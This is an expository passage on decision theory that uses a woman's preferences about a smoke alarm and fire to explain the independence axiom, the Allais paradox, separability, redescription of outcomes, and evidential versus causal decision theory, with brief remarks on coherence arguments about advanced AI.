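The flip does not violate the independence axiom. If a quiet night and a false alarm each have an even chance of being replaced by a silent fire, the two gambles are worth 5 and 4. If the replacement is a fire with a siren, they are worth 6.5 and 5.5. The replacement adds the same amount to both gambles, so it can never reverse the preference for a quiet night over a false alarm.

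All 24 strict rankings of the four nights pass these tests. We can assign higher numbers to higher-ranked nights and let the agent rank lotteries by their average number, and she will obey all four axioms.

Under the axioms, her preferences also determine the numbers in her table. We assign 1 to a quiet night and 0 to a silent fire. By continuity and independence, there is exactly one probability of a quiet night, with a silent fire otherwise, that makes the gamble as good to her as a false alarm. That probability is 0.8, and for a fire with a siren it is 0.3. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, so an even chance of a false alarm or a fire with a siren is as good to her as a 0.55 chance of a quiet night and otherwise a silent fire. The numbers in her table are the four outcomes' values (1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0) multiplied by ten.

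### What independence forbids

The woman does not violate independence, even though her preference between silence and the siren depends on a third thing, the fire. X, Y and Z in the axiom are whole nights, or lotteries over whole nights, and "siren" is not a whole night until we add whether the house is burning. Z is also something that may happen *instead of* X or Y, whereas the fire in her table happens *as well as* the siren.

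To break the axiom, she would need a much odder preference. Suppose a coin toss will bring a fire with no siren on tails and a night without a fire on heads. She violates independence if she wants a false alarm on heads, even though she prefers a quiet night to a false alarm when no coin is involved. That preference is odd because the siren would sound only when there is no fire to escape from.

The economist Paul Samuelson based his case for the axiom on this point. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), he considered two pairs of prizes, one for heads and one for tails. He argued that if the first prize in each pair is at least as good as the second, then a coin toss between the two first prizes must be at least as good as a coin toss between the two second prizes. His reason, which Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) quote in *Counterfactual Desirability*, was that "either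 heads or tails must come up: if one comes up, the other cannot". There is therefore no reason for the choice between the heads prizes to depend on the tails prizes. A fire and a siren can occur together, so Samuelson's reason doesn't apply to them.

Samuelson did not accept the independence condition at first. Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage first won him over in 1950 with an argument about making book against an agent. Later that year Samuelson found the words "mutually exclusive" more convincing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used those words to explain why lotteries leave no room for complementarity, but their book contained no explicit independence axiom. They assumed independence implicitly when they applied probabilities to whole classes of equally good lotteries, because doing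 so presupposes that swapping one lottery for an equally good one makes no difference. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published explicit versions of the axiom in 1950, and in 1952 Edmond Malinvaud explained where von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed it.

Some economists complained at the time that the independence axiom ruled out complements. HET Website's *The Early Debates* answers them with an example of two travel agencies, one giving away a ticket to Paris and the other a ticket to London. If you prefer Paris, independence requires you to still prefer the first agency when both introduce a 20 percent chance of getting vouchers for London theatres instead of the ticket. The vouchers go well with a trip to London, but you can't win both. You can still value vouchers more with a London ticket than without one, as long as you don't treat a *chance* of vouchers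 as a complement to the ticket you might have won instead.

The mistake is understandable, because the mathematics is the same. A bet on a coin has two entries, what happens on heads and what happens on tails. Savage's version of independence, the *sure-thing principle*, requires preferences to be strongly separable across these entries. If two bets have the same entry for tails, the preference between them must not depend on what that entry is. Fishburn and Wakker call the principle mathematically identical to the strong separability condition from the previous section, which economists use for bundles of goods. But expected utility theory requires separability only across the ways the world might turn out, not across the parts of a single outcome, such as fires and sirens.

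### A trader who sets fires

Another test for a fault in the woman's preferences is whether someone could make money from them. Suppose that on a quiet night a fire breaks out (-10), the siren starts (+3), the fire goes out (+5) and the siren stops (+2), completing a round trip through the four outcomes. The changes add up to zero, as they must on any round trip, because each is a difference between two of the same four numbers.

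A trader who can start fires could still profit from her. Suppose money is worth the same to her on all four nights, and measure prices in units of utility. He sets her house on fire, sells her a siren for a little under 3, puts out the fire for a little under 5, and silences the siren for a little under 2. She is back at a quiet night and almost 10 poorer. But she never agreed to the fire, and she would have asked for at least 10 to do so, which is more than he could earn from the other three steps.

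This is coercion, and the flip doesn't help him do it. He could earn the same 10 by setting the fire and selling her a quiet night in one transaction. He could do the same to anyone who dislikes fires, whatever they think of sirens.

In a *money pump*, by contrast, the victim accepts every trade, as the stamp collector with cyclic preferences did. The woman can't be exploited this way if she ranks outcomes, including what she pays, by utility and trades only for outcomes she prefers. Each trade then gives her an outcome she ranks higher than the last, so no series of trades can leave her with the same night and less money.

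Some writers on artificial intelligence try to draw much stronger conclusions from such arguments. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a large family of "coherence theorems" point towards expected utility as the only way for an agent to avoid defeating itself. In one example, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than if she had refused every trade. Yudkowsky concludes that either Alice's trades fit consistent relative values for apples and oranges, or some other way of trading would have left her with more.

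Alice doesn't need to assign a constant value to each kind of fruit to avoid that loss, however. If she always wants more fruit, she only needs to rank whole baskets and accept only trades that improve her basket. She might then give four apples for her first orange but refuse to give even one for her tenth. Similarly, the woman with the siren values it at 3 in a fire and at less than zero otherwise, yet she never makes a trade that leaves her worse off.

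The broader claim about expected utility has a more basic problem. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms to a way of representing preferences. Neither it nor Savage's theorem involves trades or implies that an agent who breaks an axiom will lose anything. "Dutch book" results do concern guaranteed losses from bets, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does link expected utility to avoiding dominated policies (those that another policy beats in some circumstances and never loses to), but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

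Money-pump arguments can close this gap only with premises about how the agent chooses. One such premise might be that what she has already turned down never affects what she will accept next. These premises could be false of a person or a machine, particularly one with incomplete preferences. The arguments do show that an agent who, like the stamp collector, takes every trade she prefers without looking ahead has good reason to avoid cycles, but this gives her no reason to have one of the 24 rankings rather than another.

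### Savage's theory, where the flip does break a rule

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a lottery as given. In 1954, Savage wanted to derive the agent's own probabilities from her preferences. In his theory, *states of the world* are ways things might be that the agent doesn't control, *consequences* are what she ends up with, and an *act* assigns a consequence to each state. The obvious way to fit the woman's afternoon choice into this format is to take "fire" and "no fire" as the states, "siren" and "silence" as the consequences, and settings of the alarm as the acts.

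Set out like this, her preferences violate Savage's axiom of *state-independence*, which requires her preference between two consequences to be the same in every state she considers possible. She prefers the siren in one state and silence in the other. Her preferences do not violate the sure-thing principle. In Fishburn and Wakker's illustration of that principle, a businessman who would want to buy a property if the Republican won the election, and also if the Democrat won, should buy it without waiting for the result. The principle does not settle what someone should do if she wants one thing in one state and the opposite in the other.

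Savage needs the rule because he infers probabilities from bets. If someone would rather win a prize if it rains than if it snows, he concludes that she thinks rain more likely. The inference fails if the prize is an umbrella, because an umbrella is more useful in rain. Similarly, the woman would rather have the siren sound on a night with a fire than on a night without one, but this doesn't show that she expects a fire.

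One repair is to include the fire in the description of the consequence, so that "siren during a fire" and "siren with no fire" are different consequences. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Savage's theory in effect requires this, because its consequences must be described as fully as outcomes. When the four nights are the consequences, utility no longer depends on the state.

The other repair keeps "siren" as a single consequence and lets its utility depend on the state, so the siren adds 3 in a fire and subtracts 2 otherwise. This makes her beliefs impossible to recover from her choices, although the description looks more natural. Suppose she thinks the probability of a fire is 0.2. A second woman thinks it is 0.5, but for her the siren adds 1.2 in a fire and subtracts 3.2 otherwise. The table gives the expected utility of each alarm, compared with having none.

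| When the alarm sounds | Probability 0.2, stakes 3 and 2 | Probability 0.5, stakes 1.2 and 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only if there is a fire | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 |
| Only if there is no fire | -0.8 × 2 = -1.6 | -0.5 × 3.2 = -1.6 |
| In both cases | -1 | -1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The two women make the same choices among these alarms, and among any lotteries over them. Any other probability of fire strictly between 0 and 1 would also fit these choices, with suitable stakes. An observer who sees a woman turn down the alarm that always sounds can't tell whether she thinks fires are rare or just hates being woken for nothing.

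The difference appears if a fire inspector convinces both women that the probability is 0.5. The first will then want even the alarm that always sounds, which is now worth 1.5 - 1 = 0.5 to her. The second already thought the probability was 0.5, so she will still refuse it. A bet on the fire could distinguish the women in advance, but only if the stake were worth the same to each of them whether or not her house had burned down, and money probably isn't. With the first repair, coin tosses between whole nights can be used to measure the stakes separately. Once the tosses establish a ratio of three to two, 0.2 is the only probability that fits the choices in the table.

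### When what might have happened matters

Some people have preferences that depend on mutually exclusive outcomes, and these preferences conflict with the independence axiom. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In it, a ticket drawn from a hundred decides the prize.

| Lottery | Tickets 1-89 | Tickets 90-99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
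| **B** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **C** | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| **D** | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A because B is certain. They also prefer C to D because a much larger prize seems worth a slightly smaller chance of winning. But A and B differ only on the last eleven tickets, and on those tickets C is the same as A and D is the same as B. Expected utility can explain the first preference only if 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $5 million plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing. The second preference requires the reverse. So the preference about the last eleven tickets flips with a background condition, namely what the other 89 would have paid.

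The economist Peter Diamond described a similar conflict in 1967. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, Ann and Bob have equal claims to a hospital's only kidney. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright, since the one who dies will at least have had a chance. But the expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of giving the kidney to Ann and giving it to Bob, so it can't be higher than both.

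Savage regarded the Allais choices as a mistake, and Richard Jeffrey agreed. According to an anecdote on the HET Website, Savage made the same choices himself when Allais showed him the problem. Fishburn gives a plausible defence of independence by describing the options as two-stage lotteries. In the first stage, both options have the same chance of giving you the same outcome. If you get that outcome, you are equally well off with either option, and otherwise you face the choice you would have had without the first stage.

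In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Johanna Thoma asks whether an agent who makes the Allais choices is failing to pursue her own ends. She imagines an agent, Frieda, who learns before choosing whether the winning ticket is among the last eleven. If it is, Frieda chooses in both problems between $1 million for certain and a gamble in which ten of the eleven tickets pay $5 million and the other pays nothing. Suppose she takes the certain million both times. In the second problem this amounts to choosing D, although she preferred C at the outset.

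The economist Peter Hammond used cases like this in 1988 to defend expected utility. In his argument, Frieda must always choose the option she most prefers among those still open, after predicting her own later choices. She must also end up with the plan she would have picked if she had settled everything at the start. Given some technical assumptions, only an expected utility maximiser can do both.

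Thoma replies that these requirements depend on incompatible ideas of what Frieda's ends are. If her ends at any moment are given by her preferences among the lotteries still open to her, she has no reason to care that her choice spoils an earlier plan. If they are given by her preferences among the lotteries she faced at the start, she has no reason to follow her latest preference when it conflicts with those earlier ones. She doesn't need to satisfy both requirements on either view.

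Another version of the argument is more damaging. Suppose Frieda can pay a dollar at the start of the second problem to bind herself to C. She will pay, because she foresees that she would otherwise end up with D. But she could have kept the dollar, waited, and then taken the gamble. Whichever ticket wins, paying leaves her a dollar worse off than if she had done that. Thoma accepts that something has gone wrong here if Frieda's ends concern only outcomes and not lotteries as such.

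On that assumption, however, a preference between lotteries is only a view about how to pursue her ends, and Frieda may be free to act against it. She could refuse to pay and then take the gamble, even though by then she would prefer the certain million. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls making a plan and carrying it out in this way *resolute choice*. It avoids the loss without changing her preferences, so Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality, in the sense of taking good means to one's ends, doesn't require separability.

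An orthodox decision theorist would object to Frieda taking the gamble. By then she prefers the million, so it seems strange to call her rational for turning it down. Thoma replies that an agent's desires about outcomes often don't determine which gamble to choose. In her example, a Cookie Monster who cares only about how many cookies he eats could reasonably keep 40 cookies or give them up for an even chance of 100. The example makes it plausible that more than one attitude to risk is permissible. It is less clear that he could reasonably settle on one attitude and then ignore it when he chose.

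Defenders of independence still argue from sequences of choices. Gustafsson does so in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, and names the supposed rationality of choices like those in the Allais paradox as the main objection to the axiom.

Bradley and Stefánsson think that the value of what happens can depend on what would have happened otherwise, and they instead build this dependence into the theory itself. They start from Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns desirabilities to propositions and doesn't assume separability, and add counterfactual propositions such as "Bob would have received the kidney if the coin had landed the other way". Suppose, for illustration, that giving either patient the kidney directly is worth 10, and that giving it to one when the other had a real chance is worth 11. The outcome of a coin toss is then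 worth 11 whichever way it lands, so the toss beats both direct gifts without its average exceeding the value of its outcomes. Allais's choices can be explained similarly if ending up with nothing is worse when one could have had a million for certain.

Bradley and Stefánsson also find a gap in Samuelson's argument. He inferred separability from what they call *ethical actualism*, the claim that unrealised possibilities don't affect the value of what actually happens. They show that one doesn't imply the other. Separability is the claim that the value of what would happen under one condition is independent of what would happen under another. Expected utility needs both claims, but they think that rationality requires neither. The philosopher John Broome, who defends separability, finds it hard to see how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. The kidney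 case is one answer to him, since it does seem to matter whether the patient who died had a chance.

An expected utility theorist can accept that answer and keep the independence axiom. If a death after a fair draw is better than a death without one, the two are different outcomes and can have different utilities. Thoma objects that the same move would make almost any pattern of choice consistent with independence, because if every feature of a lottery can go into the description of its prizes, no two lotteries need share a prize.

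## Whether the flip depends on how outcomes are described

Redescribing outcomes can also make the siren's flip disappear. So far, we have described each night by whether there is a fire and whether the siren sounds. We could instead describe it by whether there is a fire and whether the siren *matches* the situation, sounding if there is a fire and staying silent if there isn't. The four nights and their numbers stay the same.

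| | Siren matches | Siren doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| **No fire** | 10 (quiet night) | 8 (false alarm) |
| **Fire** | 3 (fire with siren) | 0 (silent fire) |

A match improves the night by 2 if there is no fire and by 3 if there is one. A fire makes the night worse by 7 if the siren matches and by 8 if it doesn't. Neither preference flips, and the interaction term has fallen from 5 to 1, although the woman's ranking hasn't changed.

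If we describe the nights by siren and match, and leave out the fire, her preference about each flips with the other. When the siren is silent, she wants a match, because a quiet night (10) beats a fire without a siren (0). When it is sounding, she wants a mismatch, because a false alarm (8) beats a fire with a siren (3). She also wants silence if there is a match and the siren if there isn't.

Any strict ranking of four outcomes can be described without flips. One attribute is whether an outcome is in the top two, and the other is whether it is the better of its pair, meaning the top two or the bottom two. If an outcome gets 2 points for being in the top two and 1 point for being the better of its pair, the totals from best to worst are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the ranking has an additive utility function. For the woman, the top two are the nights without a fire, and the better night of each pair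 is the one on which the siren matches, so this method produces the table above.

There are only three ways to describe four outcomes with two yes-or-no attributes, if we ignore the attributes' names and which value counts as "yes". The three differ in which outcome matches the best one on neither attribute. If that outcome is the worst, neither preference flips. If it is the third-best, one flips, and if it is the second-best, both do. So every strict ranking has one description with no flips, one with one flip and one with two. This is why the 24 rankings of the nights divide into three groups of eight.

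So whether a ranking is separable depends on the list of attributes we use to describe the outcomes. The woman's preferences between whole nights, and between lotteries over them, are the same whichever list we use.

We can turn her exact utilities into a sum by listing fire, siren and match as separate attributes. We start at 7.5, subtract 7.5 for a fire, add 0.5 for a siren and add 2.5 for a match, which gives totals of 10, 8, 3 and 0. But the siren now has a positive score, which is odd for someone who hates the noise. If we replace "match" with "siren during a fire", the siren's score becomes -2 instead. Listing all three attributes also means we can't apply the test for separability, which changes one attribute while holding the others fixed, because silencing the siren also changes whether it matches the fire.

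### Desert and bare differences

Moral philosophers face the same problem when they ask whether the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. On a view usually credited to Immanuel Kant, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Suppose a happy virtuous person is best, followed by an unhappy virtuous one, an unhappy vicious one and a happy vicious one. This ranking has the same structure as the siren ranking, with virtue in place of the absence of fire and happiness in place of silence. The philosopher Graham Oddie points out that a sum can fit this view if we describe people by whether they are virtuous and whether they get what they deserve.

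Oddie's interest in sums comes partly from arguments about "bare differences", which compare two cases that differ in only one respect. James Rachels, for example, imagined a man who drowns his cousin, and another who plans to but finds the cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither man seems worse than the other. Rachels inferred that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in euthanasia either. This inference requires the difference to count equally in every context. Someone who had compared only nights without a fire could use the same reasoning to conclude that a siren is always bad.

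But we can't require the values of parts to add up under every description. Oddie showed that nothing would then be better than anything else, and the siren example gives a short proof. "No fire", "no siren" and "match" are all facts about the quiet night, and any two of them imply the third. If the value of the night were the sum of the values of the two facts in any pair, each fact would have to be worth half the value of the night. Likewise, "no fire", "siren" and "mismatch" would each be worth half the value of a false alarm. "No fire" is true of both nights, so a quiet night and a false alarm would be equally good. Any two of the four nights share one such fact, so all four would be equally good.

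Oddie's solution requires the value of outcomes to be a sum under at least one list of independent attributes, and treats this as an ideal that guides the search for what has value in itself. Some preferences still fail the test. Suppose a couple will go to a concert only if both of them can go, so one free ticket is as useless as none. Two yes-or-no attributes give four outcomes, and in any sum over those attributes, two outcomes that differ in both must have the same total value as the other two. Here the pair that includes the outcome with two tickets always has the higher total, so no such list works. The single attribute "both can go" would work, but Oddie requires at least two. An agent with exactly five possible outcomes fails whatever she prefers, because the number of combinations of two or more independent attributes is always a product of smaller whole numbers and five is prime,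 and it is hard to see why that should matter to ethics.

### Looking for the basic desires

In *Is value additive?*, as in his textbook, Schwarz argues that a failure of separability is a sign that something is missing from the list of what a person cares about. He likes riding his bike and listening to music, but not both at once, because then he can't focus on either. He concludes that he must also care about being able to focus. He explains Kant's view in the same way, by adding a concern for people getting what they deserve.

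This works very well for the siren. Suppose the woman starts at 10 and loses 2 if something wakes her, 5 if the house burns and 5 if she gets hurt. A false alarm is then worth 10 - 2 = 8, a fire with a siren 10 - 2 - 5 = 3, and a fire without one 10 - 5 - 5 = 0. During a fire, the siren subtracts 2 by waking her but saves her 5 by keeping her from getting hurt, and this 5 is the interaction term.

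"Matching the fire" looks much more artificial than sleep or safety, but it is hard to say why. We defined a match in terms of fire and siren, but we could just as well take fire and match as basic and define the siren in terms of them. The siren sounds when there is a fire and a match, or when there is neither. *Atomism About Value* (2004) defends the view that the fundamental features in morality are simple, and that each makes the same contribution in every context. Desert seems not to be simple, since it relates a person's character to how well her life goes. But we can't use simplicity to decide whether the siren or the match is basic unless we can tell which features are simple without relying on the words we happen to use.

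It is more useful to ask whether someone still cares about the match once its consequences are removed, as we did to tell useful sirens from deserved punishment. The woman has no reason to care whether an alarm in an empty warehouse across town matches a fire there, so for her matching is only shorthand for other concerns. A technician testing that alarm does care. For someone who cares about desert for its own sake, desert is no more artificial than happiness.

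The missing attribute can be harder to separate from those already on the list. In an exercise from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone cares about how much pleasure she and her three friends experience, and prefers everyone to have the same amount. If she and two of the friends are at level 2, she wants the third at 2 rather than 8, but if they are at 8, she wants the third at 8. Equality is the obvious attribute to add, but it can't change while all four people's pleasure stays the same, so we can't observe how much it contributes on its own.

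If no list of attributes works, Schwarz is willing to treat the complete outcome as the only thing the agent ultimately values. Value is then a sum with one term, which fits any preferences, so his view can never conflict with them. He accepts this, and describes additivity as a constraint on how we should think about value rather than a substantive hypothesis. This seems sensible as advice to look for a missing attribute, but it gives us no reason to expect that one always exists.

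A reader of Schwarz's post raised a further difficulty with the theorems that derive sums from separability. These theorems typically assume that if one attribute can produce two values, it can also produce any needed value in between. But suppose the happiness of deserving people always matters more than the happiness of undeserving people. The possible values of desert might then form two "islands" with a gap between them. The reader wondered whether adding hypothetical outcomes could fill the gap. In Schwarz's view, the assumption might not be a serious constraint, but it needed more thought.

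### How finely to distinguish outcomes

Thoma's complaint that redescription can excuse almost any violation of independence also applies to transitivity. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered both apples, he politely takes the small one. If we describe the outcomes only by the fruit he eats, his preferences form a cycle.

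The guest's politeness explains away the cycle, because leaving the big apple for the host is different from leaving the orange. If we describe each outcome by what he takes and what he leaves, the three choices compare six different outcomes. None of them appears twice, so there can't be a cycle. But this would be true whatever he chose and whatever his reasons were.

The philosopher John Broome calls this the emptiness problem. His example is Maurice, who chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If these are two different ways of staying at home, he can rank one above Rome and the other below mountaineering. If we always allow such distinctions, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices. *Time, Hope, and Independence*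 (Faria, 2016) notes that Samuelson had a similar worry about redescription. He thought critics could fairly call his theories "irrefutable and meaningless" if he answered every counterexample by adding dimensions.

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A siren that saves your life and one that only wakes you clearly count as different, because it is rational to prefer the first. The outcomes for Sen's guest seem to count as different too, since he has a good reason to care which apple his host gets. Broome doesn't say whether Maurice's preferences are rational. If Maurice's reason is bad, his two ways of staying at home count as one outcome and his preferences are cyclic again. Broome also considers a rule that allows any distinction between outcomes but requires indifference when there is no good reason to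 prefer one, which would have the same effect on Maurice.

Others have proposed stricter limits. Faria reports that Allais would distinguish outcomes only by money, the economist Mark Machina only by physical differences, and Sen only by differences outside the agent's mind. Allais's limit is too narrow for the siren example, because it treats a false alarm and a life-saving one as the same outcome if neither costs anything. Sen's limit allows outcomes to differ in whether an apple is left for the host, but not in how the guest would feel about taking it.

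Followers of David Hume cannot accept Broome's rule. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Moderate Humeans hold that rationality requires preferences to be consistent, but that no preference is irrational on its own, whereas Broome's rule implies that some are. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans have to accept any pattern of choices between options that people could really face, because they have no principled way to stop outcomes from being redescribed.

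James Dreier tries to save the moderate view by asking whether Maurice cares about the distinction he draws, that is, whether he would prefer staying at home having turned down Rome to going mountaineering. Nobody could offer him this choice, because if he stayed at home he would be turning down mountaineering, not Rome. But if he has this preference, Dreier thinks Maurice's cycle is rational. If Maurice just hadn't noticed the cycle, his preferences are irrational. This version of the rule relies only on what Maurice wants, so a Humean can accept it.

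Mamou answers with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for other reasons. She prefers skiing to staying at home and Rome to skiing, but in Rome she feels homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She cares how she came to be in Rome, so Dreier's question about staying at home leads to the wrong verdict. Dreier could ask about every such comparison, but Mamou thinks it implausible that an agent must consider so many impossible choices to count as rational. In his view, decision theory assumes that the description includes everything relevant to the agent, and we need a separate theory to determine when it does. Philip Pettit would start from the properties an agent values and use everyday psychology to identify them. Mamou agrees that decision theory is incomplete but finds Pettit's appeal to everyday psychology unconvincing.

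Even reasonable distinctions between outcomes can create a problem for Savage's theory. Faria points out that Savage's proof assumes every outcome has a *constant act*, which produces that outcome in every state of the world. If "siren during a fire" is an outcome, its constant act would have to produce a siren during a fire even on a night without a fire. Broome acknowledges that redescription threatens the assumption, but replies that expected utility theory could be true without it.

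Faria also objects that redescription hides what motivates people. Suppose someone takes a safe option because it is safe. If the description of each prize includes whether she got it safely, her reason is folded into the outcomes, and it becomes harder to predict what she will do in a similar case. Faria would sometimes keep the outcomes simple and add the motive to the theory. *Non-expected-utility theories* do this for attitudes to risk by changing how an agent combines probabilities and utilities.

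Two experiments offer some evidence on which approach describes people better. The researchers told participants how likely they were to win an item and asked how much they wanted to win it. They didn't ask how much participants would want a given chance of winning, assuming they won, because that question presupposes the attitude the researchers were looking for. In both experiments, the probability affected how much people wanted to win. Three outliers had rated winning, on average, 5, 8 and 13 times higher when it was more likely. The researchers removed them in case a few people who had misunderstood the question were producing the result. The effect remained in each experiment, with a p-value below 0.001, which means that results this strong would occur less than once in a thousand experiments if probability made no difference.

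The researchers conclude that people can like or dislike a risk given some of its outcomes but not others. Someone might enjoy having won against the odds but not care about the odds if she loses. Bradley and Stefánsson's theory can represent this by giving the chance a different value with each outcome. This is harder to do in a theory that treats her attitude to risk as an attitude to the whole gamble, so the researchers take their results to support redescription. But Broome's rule depends on whether such desires are rational, which the experiments don't show.

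### Rocks, twitches and machines

Redescribing outcomes can make even a rock look like a utility maximiser. *On expected utility* (Carlsmith, 2022) suggests that the rock might be maximising a utility function that favours sitting still. A man who twitches at random might assign a utility of 1 to twitching in exactly that way and 0 to everything else. Someone who pays a dollar for each trade, from an apple to an orange to a pear and back to an apple, might value each fruit differently at different times.

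Carlsmith replies that these examples confuse two questions: what preferences, if any, a physical system has, and whether a given set of preferences fits expected utility. Some sets don't fit, such as those that form a cycle. Carlsmith imagines offering the twitching man two buttons, one that creates a world in which he twitches in exactly this way and another that creates a world in which he is healthy. The man wouldn't reliably choose the first. He would twitch until he hit one of the buttons by accident.

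Carlsmith mentions that people also disagree about whether theorems on expected utility tell us anything about the dangers of advanced AI. If we may invent preferences to fit whatever a machine does, calling it a utility maximiser doesn't help us predict what it will do next. Carlsmith's reply helps only if we can find out what the machine's preferences are, and he doesn't try to explain how. If a machine has always sounded an alarm when there was a fire, we could start by testing it with a fire in an empty building. If it stays silent there, the attribute that matters to its choices is probably people's safety, not whether the siren matches the fire.

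## Wanting something overall, wanting it given a condition, and welcoming the news of it

When the fire inspector raised the woman's estimate of the risk, she began to want even an alarm that always sounds, although her ranking of the four nights stayed the same. Suppose she can switch her siren on for the night or leave it off, and nothing else affects whether it sounds. We can then work out how likely a fire must be before she wants the siren on.

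Let p be the probability of a fire, which the siren does not affect. Switching the siren on adds 3 if there is a fire and subtracts 2 if there isn't, so it is worth

3p - 2(1 - p) = 5p - 2.

The 5 is the interaction term again. If she thinks the probability of a fire is 0.01, the siren is worth -1.95 to her, and at the inspector's 0.5 it is worth +0.5. Her overall preference reverses at 0.4, where the night is worth 6 to her with or without the siren. It reverses because her belief about the fire changes, while her conditional preferences stay the same.

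The turning point is the harm of a false alarm divided by that harm plus the benefit of a siren in a fire, which here is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. An agent who is more bothered by being woken, or expects less help from the siren, needs a higher probability of fire before she wants it on. For the second woman in the earlier example of state-dependent utility, the harm was 3.2 and the benefit 1.2, so the turning point is about 0.73.

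Beliefs about the fire can reverse her overall preference only because her conditional preference flips. The siren's overall value is an average of its values with and without a fire, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If both values were positive, the average would be positive whatever the weights. The agent who valued health more when she was wealthy might pay more for a cure after hearing of an inheritance, but no news about her wealth alone would make her want to be ill.

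### Bad news that she is glad to get

A real alarm responds to fires, so hearing it also gives her evidence of a fire. Suppose the probability of a fire is 0.9 if the siren sounds and 0.01 if it doesn't. In an unusually dangerous house, 110 nights might divide like this.

| | No siren | Siren |
|---|---|---|
| **No fire** | 99 nights, worth 10 each | 1 night, worth 8 |
| **Fire** | 1 night, worth 0 | 9 nights, worth 3 each |

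The ten nights with a siren are worth 3.5 on average, and the hundred without one are worth 9.9. Richard Jeffrey called an average of this kind the *desirability* of a proposition, here "the siren sounds" or "the siren doesn't sound". To find the desirability of a proposition A, we list mutually exclusive possibilities S1, S2 and so on that cover every case, and weight each by its probability given A:

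Des(A) = P(S1 | A) × Des(A and S1) + P(S2 | A) × Des(A and S2) + ...

For the siren this gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the answer doesn't depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we separated kitchen fires from other fires, the desirability of the siren would still be 3.5. In Savage's theory, by contrast, someone who describes the consequences too coarsely may get the wrong recommendation.

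*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) attributes Jeffrey's standard interpretation of desirability to Savage. On this interpretation, a proposition's desirability is its *news value*, or how much the agent would welcome learning that it is true. The siren is bad news because the woman expected a night worth about 9.3, the average of all 110 nights, before she heard it, and now she expects one worth 3.5.

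She is still glad that the siren went off. With a 0.9 probability of fire, the same night without a siren would have been worth only 1 to her, so the siren improved her prospects by 2.5 (5p - 2 with p = 0.9). This is a *causal* evaluation, because it holds the chance of a fire fixed and changes only the siren. The drop from 9.9 to 3.5 is an *evidential* comparison of nights without a siren and nights with one, and most of that drop comes from fires being more likely on nights with a siren.

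Silence from the alarm is good news, but it would be a mistake to take the battery out for that reason. Without a battery, the ten fires would still happen, and the 110 nights would average about 9.1 instead of 9.3. Removing the battery also ranks below leaving it in under *evidential decision theory*, which ranks acts by their desirability, because the act being ranked is removing the battery, and a missing battery is no evidence that the house is safe.

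The advice differs when the act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. Suppose the woman has to press a button to sound the siren, and knows she tends to press it when she has half-noticed smoke in her sleep. She thinks the probability of a fire is 0.9 if she presses, 0.01 if she doesn't, and 0.5 overall. An evidential theorist who uses these conditional probabilities gets 3.5 for pressing and 9.9 for not pressing, and tells her not to press. A *causal decision theorist* keeps the probability of fire at 0.5 for both options, gets 5.5 for pressing and 5 for not pressing, and tells her to press. The causal advice seems right, since not pressing won't put out a fire. An evidential theorist could reply that the urge to press already gives her the evidence about smoke, so pressing adds none, but this reply works only if she notices the urge.

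Kment works through the standard example of this conflict, Newcomb's problem, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. You will receive a closed box and may also take an open one containing $1,000. Yesterday a very reliable oracle predicted your choice. The closed box contains $1 million if she predicted that you would leave the open box, and nothing otherwise. If you are 99 percent confident that she predicted correctly, whatever you choose, leaving the open box has an evidential value of $990,000 and taking it has an evidential value of $11,000. But your choice can't change what is in the closed box, so taking the open one always adds $1,000.

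Many philosophers think this settles the matter in favour of causal theory, but Arif Ahmed has described bets on which the theory does badly. In one, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and each choice is a bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe made it inevitable that you would keep it down. If you raise it, you win $10 if this was inevitable and lose $1 if it wasn't. If you keep it down, you win $1 if this was inevitable and lose $10 if it wasn't. Keeping your arm down is therefore sure to win $1, and raising it is sure to lose $1. But raising it pays $9 more than keeping it down whatever yesterday's state was, so on the usual version of causal theory you should raise it.

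Kment agrees with Ahmed that this is wrong, and combines the two theories. On Kment's proposal, you evaluate an act evidentially on the assumption that facts outside your influence determine what you will do, and causally on the assumption that they don't. You then average the two results, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is. Kment therefore has to restrict the attractive principle that you should choose one option over another if it does better whatever the facts outside your influence are. These theories disagree about which probabilities to combine with the utilities, but none of them requires the woman to rank her four nights differently.

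### What "if there is a fire" can mean

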